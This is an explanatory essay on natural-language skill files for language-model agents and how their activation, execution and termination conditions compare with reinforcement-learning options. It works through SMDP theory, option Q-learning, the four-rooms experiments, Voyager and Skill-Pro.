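# Natural-language skills for language-model agents: when a stored procedure starts, how it is carried out, and when it ends

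## Why agents store procedures, and what counts as a skill

In work on language-model agents, a skill is a short, reusable text that describes when to start one kind of job, which steps to take, and when to stop. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading text about its surroundings and producing actions. Its skill library is the set of skills it can use. People write many skills by hand, and agents write others from their own past attempts. The idea is older than language models. It comes partly from psychology, where procedural memory means knowing how to do something, and partly from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. The closest concept in reinforcement learning is the "option", a stretch of behaviour with its own rules for starting and stopping.

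### The agent loop and the context window

A language model on its own only produces text. A developer makes it an agent by connecting it to an environment where it can act, such as a command line, a web browser or a game. The agent then works in a loop, which Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) write as oₜ → rₜ → aₜ → oₜ₊₁ in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*. At step t, the model receives an observation oₜ, such as the output of a failed software test. It produces some reasoning rₜ and then an action aₜ, such as a command to open the file named in the error message. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result as the next observation, oₜ₊₁. The loop repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of budget.

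A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) call it "stateless" in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*. Information can influence step 50 only if the surrounding software includes it in the text sent to the model at that step. The maximum length of that text is the context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) equates this window with the agent's working memory. Sumers and colleagues use "working memory" a little more broadly, for everything the software holds between calls and may copy into the next prompt.

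A new task normally starts with a fresh context window, so the agent loses whatever it worked out last time. In *SoK*, a review of the field, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that has fixed a hundred null-pointer exceptions (a common programming error) and approaches the next one as if it were new. This slightly overstates the problem, because the model's weights already contain a good deal of general know-how about debugging. But they lack local details, such as that this project's tests need a running database or that this team writes its dates year first. An agent without stored procedures has to rediscover such details every time, which uses extra tokens, and it may settle on a different procedure each time. Developers could retrain the model on its past work, but Sumers and colleagues point out that storing useful language is cheaper and quicker than updating the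 weights.

### States, actions and rewards in a small game

Reinforcement learning has a compact set of terms for this loop, and a text game is a convenient way to learn them. Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) use the opening of *Zork*, a 1980 adventure game, as an example in their paper on *TextWorld*, a software environment for training agents on text games. The player stands in a field west of a white house, next to a small mailbox. The player types "open mailbox", and the game prints that this reveals a leaflet. The player types "take leaflet", and the game prints "Taken."

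The *state* is the complete internal condition of the game, including where every object is, which doors are locked, and what the closed mailbox contains. The player sees only the printed text, which is the *observation*. An *action* is one command. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or a probability for each possible action. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after acting. In most text games, it is the number of points the agent has just scored.

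Suppose the game pays 10 points for reading the leaflet and nothing for anything else. An agent that opens the mailbox, takes the leaflet and reads it collects rewards of 0, 0 and 10. Its *return* is the sum of rewards from a given point onward, with later rewards counting for less. *Discounting* multiplies each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning informed by Natural Language* (2021) gives this sum as the quantity to maximise. With γ = 0.9, the return from the start is 0.9² × 10, or 8.1. An agent that first spends two commands walking round the house gets 0.9⁴ × 10, about 6.6.

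Discounting favours short routes, but it also reduces the value of distant rewards. Ten points on the twentieth command are worth only about 1.35 at the start. Such delays are common in text games, where Côté and colleagues estimate that even the best play usually earns roughly one positive reward every 10 to 20 steps. An agent that picks single commands gets very little information about which of them earned the points. If it can pick "empty the mailbox" as one unit, it has fewer decisions to consider.

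The same terms apply to office work or programming. For a coding agent, the state is everything on the computer, the observation is the output of the last command, and the reward might be 1 when the tests pass. The policy is the model together with the text in its context window, because the same weights produce different actions under different prompts. Adding a skill to the window changes the policy, so a frozen model, one whose weights do not change, can still get better at a job.

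### Skills, tools, plans, memories and templates

Agents also use several other things that people easily confuse with skills. Take the job of filling in PDF forms:

| | Example | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A function that takes a PDF file and returns a list of its form fields | Any guidance on when to call it or what to do with the list |
| Plan | "Find the fields in this visa application, ask Ms Ortiz for her passport number, fill in page 2, save" | A use beyond this one form |
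| Episodic memory | "On 3 March the date field rejected 03/03/26 and accepted 2026-03-03" | Instructions: it is a record of what happened |
| Prompt template | "Fill in {file} with the following data: {data}" | A condition for using it and a condition for stopping |

A skill for the same job might read: "When a user wants a PDF form completed, list the fields, match each one to the user's data, ask for whatever is missing, and write dates year first. Stop once every required field has a value and the file opens." The skill calls the tool in the table's first row. It keeps the useful part of the visa plan but leaves out Ms Ortiz, and all it keeps from the episode of 3 March is the instruction to write dates year first.

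These boundaries follow Jiang and colleagues, who compare a tool to a system call and a skill to a library routine built on top of it. The distinction between tool and skill seems clear. Zhou and colleagues observe that a search tool comes with no advice on when searching is better than relying on what the agent has already stored, so somebody has to supply it. The distinction between template and skill is less clear. A natural-language skill also ends up as text in the context window, and if someone adds one sentence to a template on when to use it and another on when to stop, the template has, on most readings, become a skill. The two differ in what the text contains and in whether the agent can find it without a person pasting it in.

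### From production rules to Agent Skills

Cognitive architectures, which are computer models of the fixed machinery of a mind, stored procedures as production rules decades before language models existed. Each rule pairs a condition with an action. Sumers and colleagues reproduce a thermostat example from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (1972): if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace. ACT-R and Soar, two of the best-known architectures, both test the conditions in procedural memory against the current contents of working memory. When several candidates match, a *utility* learned from past rewards helps to pick one (Laird, 2022, *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*).

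Soar and ACT-R also had an answer to the null-pointer problem. When Soar has no rule that settles what to do next, it opens a subgoal, reasons to a result, and saves that result as a new rule that skips the reasoning next time. ACT-R merges two rules that fire in succession. The merged rule starts with a low utility, so it replaces the original pair only after the system has relearned it enough times. As Sumers and colleagues explain, these systems needed many rules written in advance and worked only in domains that logical predicates could describe. A language model can instead take any text as a condition.

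*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays the game Minecraft, brought the skill library to language models. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to propose a task and then write a program to accomplish it. The agent ran the program, added the game's messages and any errors to the prompt, and tried again, for up to four rounds. A second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. If it was, the agent stored the program in the library, indexed by an embedding of its description (a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together). For each new task, the agent retrieved the five programs whose descriptions were closest to a rough outline of the solution. The skills were code, and natural language was used only to find them. They needed no separate stopping rule, because a program ends when its last line has run.

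To test whether the library helped, Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as crafting a compass, with three attempts at each. The full system succeeded in all 12 attempts and averaged 18 to 21 rounds of prompting, depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 attempts but took 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT, a popular agent program of the time, failed all 12 attempts by itself and completed 4 with *Voyager*'s library. The library therefore mostly made the full system faster, and adding it to a weaker agent led to success only some of the time. Three attempts per task is a small sample, but the results fit another of the experiments, in which the library made no clear difference to the first wooden and stone tools and began to help with iron tools, once it contained skills the agent could reuse.

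When Wang and colleagues removed the second GPT-4's verdict, the agent discovered 73% fewer different items. That verdict had both ended an attempt and determined what was kept in the library.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, applied the idea to procedures written in prose instead of as programs. Its engineers developed skills while working on Claude Code, a programming agent that handled general work well but often lacked a particular business's procedures. The company launched skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard, Agent Skills, that December. On 22 October 2026 it gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, Block and OpenAI had founded under the Linux Foundation. The foundation now hosts ten projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies will maintain the standard as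 individuals.

Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that more than 70 agent platforms, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, have adopted skills, with 1 million skills published and nearly 280 million installations. According to Jones's *Agent Skills*, a post on the foundation's website, the skill and installation counts come from seven months of activity on a single registry, skills.sh. Andrew Qu of the web-hosting company Vercel built that registry, according to Anthropic's *How Vercel built an ecosystem on the open skills standard*. Totals differ widely between platforms. Earlier in 2026, Zhou and colleagues listed about 90,000 skills on skills.sh and over 700,000 on a rival platform, SkillsMP. These numbers strongly suggest that people want to write and share skills, but they are not evidence that the skills work, because installation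 counts include skills that people downloaded but no agent ever used.

### What a SKILL.md file contains

A skill in this format is a folder with a text file named SKILL.md inside it. The file opens with a short header and continues with instructions. Here is one for the mailbox game, made up for illustration:

```
---
name: search-container
description: Opens a closed container and takes what is inside.
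  Use when the room text mentions a closed box, chest or mailbox.
---
1. Open the container.
2. If it is locked, check the inventory for a key and try once more.
3. Take each object that the game lists.
Stop when the container is empty or a second attempt to open it fails.
```

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the header to have a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The description should cover what the skill does and when to use it, and the specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. The instructions can take any form, though the specification recommends numbered steps, sample inputs and outputs, and common edge cases. The folder may also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents, and assets such as templates. Claude Code Docs' *Extend Claude with skills* suggests writing a skill when a user keeps pasting the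 same checklist or procedure into the chat.

The agent loads a skill in stages. At startup it loads only the names and descriptions, about 100 tokens per skill. When a task seems to match a description, it loads the full instructions, which Agent Skills recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the remaining files only if the task requires them. With 200 skills installed, the descriptions take up about 20,000 tokens, whereas 200 full sets of instructions at the recommended limit would take up a million.

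Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* follows one request through these stages. The window first holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the descriptions of all installed skills, and the user's message about a PDF. Claude then reads the PDF skill's SKILL.md with an ordinary file-reading command. That file mentions a second one, forms.md, which explains how to fill in forms, and Claude reads it too because this task involves a form. Claude starts the task after reading both files. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts the form fields, and Claude can run it without loading either the script or the PDF into the window.

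The official Agent Skills overview lists three stages: discovery, activation and execution. It has no stage for ending. The format requires a description, which should cover when to use the skill, but has no field for when to stop. A skill's author who wants a stopping rule has to put it in the instructions, as in the last line of the mailbox example, and the model has to find it there and follow it.

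## Options in reinforcement learning

The definition of an option requires a rule for stopping, which the Agent Skills format does not. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) wanted the smallest change to reinforcement learning that would let an agent choose a long course of action, such as travelling to a distant city, as easily as a single movement. They chose the word "option" partly to avoid confusion with existing terms for similar ideas, such as "macro-action" and "behaviour", and partly to have one name for both single actions and long courses of action.

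### The three parts of an option

The Markov decision process, or MDP, is the usual mathematical model of an agent that acts and receives rewards. It consists of a set of states, the primitive actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the expected reward, and the discount factor γ. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the mailbox game, opening the mailbox reveals the leaflet whether or not the player has already walked round the house.

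An option on an MDP is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- π, the option's policy, gives the probability of each primitive action in each state while the option runs.
- β, the termination condition, gives for each state s a probability β(s), between 0 and 1, that the option ends when the agent arrives there.

An agent can choose an option in any state in the option's initiation set, I. It then draws an action from the option's policy, π, and the environment moves to a new state. The option ends there with the probability that β assigns to that state. Otherwise, the agent draws another action from π and the process repeats. When the option ends, the agent chooses again from the options whose initiation sets contain its current state. The test for stopping comes after each action, so every option lasts at least one step.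 An option also ends when the game or task ends.

"Empty the mailbox" is a simple option. Its initiation set contains the states in which the player stands beside a mailbox that is closed or still holds something. Its policy opens a closed mailbox and takes an object from an open one. The termination probability β is 1 when the mailbox is open and empty, or when the player is somewhere else, and 0 otherwise. In the opening scene, the policy picks "open mailbox". The leaflet is still inside, so β is 0 and the option continues with "take leaflet". β is then 1, and the option ends after two primitive actions that required only one decision from the agent.

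The table shows how the same three parts describe other behaviour. The door and the battery charger are examples from Sutton and colleagues.

| Option | Initiation set I | Policy π | Termination condition β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | States with a door present | Reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it | 1 when the door is open |
| Dock with the battery charger | States with the charger in sight | Drive to the charger and connect | 1 when the robot has docked or can no longer see the charger |
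| Move up once | States in which "up" is available | Always "up" | 1 everywhere |

The last row is a primitive action written as an option. It always ends after one step because β is 1 everywhere. An agent can therefore treat everything it might do as an option, so an algorithm that chooses among options needs no separate procedure for single actions.

The charger example also shows why it helps to define I and β together. The robot's docking policy has to work only where the charger is in sight, because the option cannot start anywhere else and ends as soon as the charger is out of sight. Sutton and colleagues find it natural to assume that an option can start in any state where it might continue, so the initiation set for the mailbox includes the half-finished state, with the mailbox open and the leaflet still inside.

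Researchers still use this definition. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) uses the same triple and the same step-by-step execution. However, many papers leave out the initiation set. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) lets every option start in every state. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of this branch of reinforcement learning, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) describe this simplification as common. It saves work, but experiments in a small grid of rooms suggest that it can have serious drawbacks.

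### Why a timeout needs memory

In a *Markov option*, π and β depend only on the current state. Such an option cannot time out after 20 steps, because the state does not record how long the option has been running. If the agent is in the same state on step 3 and on step 20, β has the same value both times.

A *semi-Markov option* can count its own steps, because its policy and termination condition may depend on everything that has happened since the option started, including states, actions and rewards, but on nothing earlier. The mailbox skill in the previous section needs the same kind of memory, because the agent must stop when a second attempt to open the container fails. Unless the game records failed attempts, the current state does not show whether an attempt is the first or the second.

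Klissarov and colleagues describe a way to avoid the extra memory. The option ends with probability 1/H at every step instead of after exactly H steps. Its average duration is still H, and it remains Markov, but individual runs vary a lot in length. With H = 20, about 23% of runs end within five steps, and about 13% last longer than 40.

An agent also needs memory to carry out two options in a row. Sutton and colleagues give the example of picking up an object and then putting one down. A robot whose hand is around a cup on a table should tighten its grip during the first option and let go during the second, even though the cup, the hand and the table are in the same positions. An observer has to know which option is running to predict the robot's next movement, so the combination of two Markov options is usually only semi-Markov.

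### The theorem: an MDP with options is a semi-Markov decision process

An agent with a set of options chooses among them using a *policy over options*, written μ, which gives the probability of choosing each available option in each state. An MDP cannot quite describe these choices, because every action in an MDP takes exactly one step. A *semi-Markov decision process*, or SMDP, allows actions to take different and unpredictable amounts of time. Methods for planning and learning in SMDPs already existed, so Sutton and colleagues could use them if they showed that options fit the model.

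Their theorem says that for any MDP and any fixed set of options on it, the process of choosing only among those options, and running each one to its end, is an SMDP. To prove it, one has to supply the four things that make up an SMDP:

1. A set of states. These are the states of the original MDP.
2. A set of actions. These are the options.
3. An expected discounted reward for each action in each state.
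4. A joint probability distribution over the next state and the time taken to reach it.

If option o starts in state s, its expected discounted reward and the probability that it ends in state s′ after k steps depend only on s and o. This is because the MDP's transitions and rewards don't depend on earlier states, and the option's behavior doesn't depend on anything before it started. At each step, the option's policy gives the probability of each action, the MDP gives the probability of each next state and the expected reward, and β gives the probability that the option ends there. Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the path's probability. Adding up the probabilities of all paths that end in s′ after k steps gives the probability of that outcome, and averaging the discounted rewards over all paths gives the expected reward.

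An earlier technical report, *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1998), called the theorem "a simple observation" that follows almost directly from the definitions. Parr's doctoral thesis of the same year, *Hierarchical Control and Learning for Markov Decision Processes*, proved a very similar result in detail. The theorem matters mainly because it lets standard planning and learning methods work on options with the same convergence guarantees. Klissarov and colleagues point out that options may reduce hundreds of primitive steps to a handful of decisions.

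To plan, the agent needs a model of each option, consisting of the expected reward while the option runs and a discounted probability of ending in each state. Sutton and colleagues compute the discounted probability for a state s′ by multiplying the probability of ending there after k steps by γᵏ and summing over all k. Suppose an option always ends in the same hallway, after three steps half the time and after five steps the other half. With γ = 0.9, the discounted probability is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.66. If being in the hallway is worth 1, starting this option is worth 0.66. The planner can use this number without simulating the steps.

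Klissarov and colleagues discuss several limits of the theorem. It assumes that each option runs until β ends it, so it does not cover an agent that interrupts an option early or mixes the policies of several options at once. It also assumes that the set of options is fixed. If an agent is still learning an option's policy, the results of choosing that option change over time, and the values the agent learned earlier reflect the option's earlier policy. Finally, the proof assumes that the state at the start of each option contains everything relevant to what happens next.

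### The value of an option and how to learn it

The *option value* Q(s, o) is the expected return from starting option o in state s, running it to its end, and then choosing further options by a given rule. If the rule is always to pick the best option in the set, Q(s, o) is the optimal option value. An agent that knew all the optimal values would only have to choose the available option with the highest value.

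An agent can estimate these values from experience. Q-learning is a standard method for learning the values of single actions, and the version for options changes the estimate each time an option ends:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Here s is the state where the option started, s′ is the state where it ended, and k is the number of steps it took. The reward r is the discounted total the agent collected along the way. The maximum is over all options o′ available in s′. The *target*, r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′), is a new estimate of the option's value. The step size α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target.

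Suppose an option runs for k = 3 steps and yields no reward (r = 0). The best option in the state where it ends has a value of 1, and γ = 0.9. The target is 0 + 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729. If the old estimate was 0.5 and α = 0.5, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.729 − 0.5) = 0.6145.

If the option had taken six steps to reach the same state, the target would have been 0.9⁶, or about 0.531, and the new estimate about 0.516. The factor γᵏ therefore makes a slow option less valuable than a fast one that leads to the same state.

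These estimates converge to the optimal option values under roughly the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning. The agent has to keep trying every option in every state, and the step size has to shrink at a suitable rate. "Optimal" here means the best result possible with the given set of options, which may be worse than the best result possible in the MDP if the set does not include all the primitive actions. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a stuck door that opens only with an unusual push and jiggle. A ready-made option for opening doors may fail on it, whereas an agent that chooses its own movements could still open it. Sutton and colleagues note that primitive actions alone can ultimately do as well as options, so the potential benefit of options is faster planning and learning.

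With this update, the agent learns nothing until the option ends. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) classes such methods as "inter-option" algorithms. An agent that can look inside its options can learn more from the same experience. For example, when a Markov option passes through ten states, it could have started in any of them, so one run can provide ten updates. The agent can also update other options that would have chosen the same actions. According to *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008), a single update per option is too inefficient in practice, and most implementations use this *intra-option learning* or something similar.

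### Planning in four rooms

Sutton and colleagues tested options in a small grid of four rooms, with one-cell hallways connecting neighbouring rooms. Each cell is a state, and the four primitive actions are up, down, left and right. An action moves the agent in the intended direction with probability 2/3. Otherwise the agent moves in one of the other three directions, each with probability 1/9. If the move would take it into a wall, it stays where it is.

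Each room has two exits, and the researchers wrote one option for each exit, for a total of eight hallway options. An option's initiation set contains all the cells of its room, plus the hallway cell at the other exit. Its policy takes a shortest path to the target hallway while keeping a low risk of entering the wrong one. β is 0 inside the room and 1 everywhere outside it, including the hallways. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for any other move, with γ = 0.9.

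In the planning experiments, the agent already had correct models of all its actions and options. The planner started with a value of 1 for the goal and 0 for every other cell. On each pass through the grid, it gave every cell the value of the best available action or option there, calculated from the previous pass's values.

The first goal was in a hallway. With primitive actions alone, accurate values spread by one cell per pass, because a single action connects a cell only to its neighbours. After two passes, most of the grid still had a value of 0. With the hallway options alone, the first pass gave accurate values to every cell in the two rooms next to the goal, and the second did so for the whole grid. The planner then had a complete and optimal policy, although the values still changed slightly in later passes. Each pass also took less computation, because the planner compared only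 two hallway options per cell, each with two possible outcomes, instead of four actions with four outcomes each.

This goal suited the options unusually well because some of them ended there. The second goal was in the middle of a room, where no hallway option ends. Inside the room β is 0, so each option continues until the agent leaves. In the planner's models, the options lead only to hallways, so the value of a goal in the middle of a room cannot spread to any other cell. The planner cannot solve the task with these options alone, however many passes it makes.

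Adding the four primitive actions solved the problem. For the first two passes, values spread from the goal one cell at a time until they reached a hallway. From the third pass onwards, the hallway options spread them from room to room. In the third pass, the lower right corner cell got its first value from a plan to go up to the hallway and back down to the goal, which a more direct route replaced in the next pass. By the fourth pass, values were close to correct everywhere. Without the hallway options, only cells within three steps of the goal would have had a value above 0 by then.

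Sutton and colleagues chose this planning method because it is simple, but they say it is impractical for large problems, which have too many states to go through even once. They also warn that options do not always reduce the computation needed for planning, and that too many macros (fixed sequences of actions) can slow planning down.

### Learning in four rooms, and a less favourable test

An agent without models has to find the goal by trial and error. Sutton and colleagues ran the Q-learning update on the same two goals with three sets of choices: primitive actions, hallway options, and both together. The agent started each episode in the upper left corner. It picked a choice at random with probability 0.1 and otherwise took the one with the highest estimated value.

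Agents with hallway options reached the goal much faster from the first episode than the agent with only primitive actions. When the goal was in a hallway, they kept this lead throughout the experiment. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent with only hallway options did worst in the long run. It could not go to the goal deliberately and reached it only when an unreliable move happened to put it there on the way between hallways. The agent with both hallway options and primitive actions did not have this problem, though its advantage over the agent with only primitive actions was smaller than when the goal was in a hallway.

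Sutton and colleagues also showed that an agent can learn the value of options it never uses. They placed the goal in a hallway, had the agent pick only primitive actions at random, and applied intra-option updates to every hallway option that would have chosen the same action. The estimated option values approached the correct ones.

Jong and colleagues later used almost the same 104-cell grid, with the goal near the lower right corner, and got a much less favourable result. They gave an agent four ready-made options, one leading to each hallway, and let it start them from almost anywhere in the grid. The agent could still use all the primitive actions, but it learned more slowly than one with no options.

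The problem was exploration. Until the agent had found the goal once, all its estimates were 0 and it chose at random. Whenever it picked an option, it ended up in a hallway, at least five steps from the goal. In most cells, half of its eight choices were options, so it had about a 3% chance of picking five primitive actions in a row, and those five also had to lead in the right direction. In the 1999 experiment, the agent had two hallway options and four primitive actions in each room, and the mid-room goal was only about two steps from the nearest hallway. These differences probably explain much of the disagreement.

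Either of two changes fixed the problem. In one version, the agent received its options only after 20 episodes, when it had already learned roughly where the goal was. In the other, it had the options from the start, but their initiation sets left out the room containing the goal. Both agents learned faster than the one without options. The options' policies were the same in all these runs, so the difference came entirely from when and where the agent could start them. Jong and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since programmers normally try to make a subroutine as widely usable as possible.

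Jong and colleagues also questioned earlier evidence for options. In several previous studies, agents had created their own options partway through learning, using *experience replay*, which means updating the estimates again from stored experience. The researchers compared such an agent with one that replayed its experience the same number of times but created no options, and both improved by the same amount. In another test, they started all estimates at a high value, a common way to make an agent try everything. Options then made no difference to learning speed, even when one led straight to the goal, because the agent still had to try every inferior choice before ruling it out.

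Options did help when they replaced primitive actions instead of adding to them. One agent could use only options in the three rooms without the goal, and only primitive actions in the room with it. It learned very quickly because it never had to explore most of the grid one cell at a time. But the researchers had told it which room contained the goal. Without that information, the agent would have had to explore the other rooms first, which is the work the options were supposed to save.

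## A skill written as three conditions, and how far it resembles an option

In the four-room experiments, each option was a set of cells, a table of moves and a rule for ending. In *Skill-Pro*, Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026) keep the same three parts but write them in English for a language model to interpret. They presented the paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference whose website lists it under an earlier name, *ProcMEM*. *Skill-Pro* follows the options framework closely enough that one can check which results about options carry over.

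### The Skill-MDP

Mi and colleagues describe the agent's situation as a *Skill-MDP*, which is an MDP with a skill library added:

M = (S, A, Ω, P, R, γ)

The states S and primitive actions A are expressed in natural language. P, R and γ are, as before, the transition probabilities, reward and discount factor, and Ω is the skill library.

The agent acts in two stages. A selector, μ, picks a skill ω from the library, given the current state. A frozen language model then reads the state and the skill and produces a primitive action a. The probability of a particular skill and action is the product of the two:

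π(ω, a | s) = μ(ω | s, Ω) × π_LLM(a | s, ω)

If the selector picks a skill with probability 0.8, and the model then outputs "open mailbox" with probability 0.9, the probability of both is 0.72. The selector chooses skills by text similarity or estimated value. The selector and the model's weights stay fixed, so the agent improves only when a model adds, rewrites or deletes skills based on past attempts.

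Each skill is a triple ω = ⟨I, π, β⟩, in the same symbols as an option:

- The activation condition, I, describes the observable situations in which the skill applies.
- The execution procedure, π, lists the steps to follow while the skill is active.
- The termination condition, β, describes when the skill should end. β(s) is 1 if the state s fits the description and 0 otherwise.

In an option, π is a function that gives a probability for each action, but in a skill, π is a list of instructions, which gives no probabilities until a model reads it. The skill's policy is therefore the model together with the list, written π_LLM(a | s, ω).

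### A skill for the first move of Mastermind

Mi and colleagues illustrate the triple with a skill called StrategicPlanning, which their agents use in the code-breaking game Mastermind. The secret code has four different digits from 1 to 6, and the player has 20 turns to guess it. After each guess, the game returns a black peg for every correct digit in the correct place and a white peg for every correct digit in the wrong place.

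| Part | Text of the skill | Meaning in Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Activation condition | "When the task begins and no prior information or feedback is available" | The player has not guessed yet |
| Execution procedure, first step | "Establish an initial hypothesis space based on the task constraints" | Work out which codes the rules allow (there are 360) |
| Execution procedure, second step | "Generate a diverse exploratory action that maximally reduces uncertainty" | Make the guess that should rule out the most codes |
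| Termination condition | "Terminate after the first exploratory action is executed and feedback is observed" | Stop when the pegs for the first guess arrive |

In one recorded game, the agent opened with 1 2 3 4 and received two white pegs and no black ones, which left 84 of the 360 codes. The skill contributed little to this result. Guesses and codes must both use four different digits, so renaming the digits turns any legal opening into any other. If all codes are equally likely, every opening is equally informative, and the second step cannot pick a better one. The first step might help with later guesses, but only if the software keeps the model's reasoning in later prompts. An appendix gives a version adapted to Mastermind, with an extra step that is more relevant to the rest of the game because it sets up a way of tracking past moves.

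StrategicPlanning can start only at the beginning and lasts one step, so as an option it would be hardly more than a primitive action. Other skills can last longer, but probably not much longer on average. In Mi and colleagues' reuse experiments, the agent retrieved a skill on about 59% of steps. If some skill was active throughout, each lasted about 1.7 steps on average. Skills this short can offer little of the speed-up that the hallway options gave the planner.

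### The active skill has to persist

In the Skill-MDP formula, the agent chooses a skill again at every step. But Mi and colleagues write that the selector picks a new skill only when the current one has terminated. The formula doesn't express this rule because it includes neither the previous skill nor the termination condition β.

Zhang and Whiteson (2019), in *DAC*, give the complete rule for options. In the notation of *Skill-Pro*, the probability of each skill at step t is:

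p(ωₜ | sₜ, ωₜ₋₁) = (1 − β(sₜ)) × 1[ωₜ = ωₜ₋₁] + β(sₜ) × μ(ωₜ | sₜ, Ω)

Here β is the termination condition of the previous skill, ωₜ₋₁. The term 1[ωₜ = ωₜ₋₁] is 1 if the skill stays the same and 0 if it changes. The first half of the sum covers the case in which the old skill continues, and the second half the case in which it ends and the selector chooses again. At the very first step there is no previous skill, so the selector simply chooses. The probability of a skill and an action together is then:

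π(ωₜ, aₜ | sₜ, ωₜ₋₁) = p(ωₜ | sₜ, ωₜ₋₁) × π_LLM(aₜ | sₜ, ωₜ)

Suppose the agent has opened the mailbox but not yet taken the leaflet. If the selector ran again now, it would pick "empty the mailbox" with probability 0.3 and "explore the garden" with probability 0.7. Under the shorter formula, the agent abandons the leaflet 70% of the time. Under the complete formula, β is 0, so the agent always continues. If β were 0.2, as it could be for an option, the agent would keep the same skill with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. The two formulas agree when every skill ends after one step, as StrategicPlanning does, or when the selector would pick the same skill again.

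As with the robot and the cup, predicting the agent's next action now requires knowing which skill is active. Zhang and Whiteson handle this by combining the previous option and the current state into one larger state. Choosing options then becomes an ordinary MDP with one decision per step, so standard training algorithms apply. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) builds a semi-Markov decision process on the same kind of pair. For a language-model agent, the software only needs to store the name of the active skill next to the transcript.

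### Definitions with more parts

Jiang and colleagues define a skill by four parts, S = (C, π, T, R):

- C, the applicability condition, takes the current observation and the agent's goal and returns 1 if the skill is appropriate.
- π, the policy, takes the observation and the history so far and returns either a primitive action or a call to another skill.
- T, the termination condition, takes the observation, the history and the goal and returns 1 when the skill has finished, whether or not it succeeded.
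- R, the interface, consists of a name, a list of parameters and a type of return value.

For the PDF skill in the first section, R might be the name "fill-form", with a file and the user's data as parameters and the completed file as the return value. Jiang and colleagues argue that a skill needs all four parts. Without C, the skill has no criteria of its own for when to select it. Without T, the caller has no signal for when to resume. Without R, no program can call the skill, and without π there is nothing to carry out.

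They present R as their addition to the options framework, arguing that a higher-level policy picks options implicitly instead of calling them. This overstates the contrast a little, since picking an option from a set is also a way of calling it. Options do lack parameters and return values. The four-room agent needed a separate option for each exit, whereas one skill could take the exit as a parameter.

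Jiang and colleagues allow the software that manages the agent to supply C and T, so a SKILL.md file without a stopping rule can still count as a skill if that software decides when it ends. They also note that many systems compute a score between 0 and 1 for C and apply a threshold.

*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) proposes defining a skill by six parts: an activation condition, instructions, constraints, tools, an execution policy and intended effects. This definition separates the instructions from the policy that carries them out, which avoids the double meaning of π in *Skill-Pro*. It also allows a skill to activate only if the current context permits every tool the skill declares, which software can check by comparing the declared tools with the permitted ones. For example, a PDF skill that runs a Python script cannot start in a session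 that forbids running code.

None of the six parts is a termination condition. Badhe and colleagues write the execution of a skill as a single change from one state to the next, so a skill that makes 40 tool calls looks the same as one that makes a single call. This omits the duration k, which a semi-Markov decision process needs to discount by γᵏ. The intended effects could serve as a partial stopping rule, for example by ending the PDF skill when the form is complete. But if the file is corrupt, the form is never completed, and the definition includes no other way to end the attempt. *SIRI* (2026), a method for training agents with skills, also leaves out termination and defines a skill as a strategy plus a description of when it applies.

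### Who decides, and how exactly

*Skill-Pro*'s definition is the closest of these to an option because it has the same three parts and no others. The table compares how each part works in practice.

| Part | Who evaluates it | Exact or judged | How it is learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option: initiation set | A program checks whether the state belongs to the set | Exact | Usually by hand; many systems allow every state |
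| Skill: activation condition | The selector compares the text with the state, using embeddings or a language model | Judged | A model rewrites the text after past attempts |
| Option: policy | A program draws an action from the stated probabilities | Exact | By hand, or from reward |
| Skill: execution procedure | The frozen model reads the steps and produces an action | Judged | A model rewrites the steps |
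| Option: termination condition | A program stops with probability β(s) | Exact | By hand, or from reward |
| Skill: termination condition | A language model reads the text and answers "done" or "continue" | Judged | A model rewrites the text |

An option's policy is exact in the sense that it gives a definite probability for each action, even if it is a badly trained neural network. The termination text of StrategicPlanning is less exact. If the first guess breaks the rules and the game returns an error message, one reader may count that as feedback and another may not.

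The learning column does not show that options and skills change in steps of different sizes. Gradient methods for options, such as those Zhang and Whiteson review, change π and β by small numerical amounts. Rewriting a sentence in a skill can change the agent's behaviour a lot or not at all, and the only way to find out is to have a model read the new sentence.

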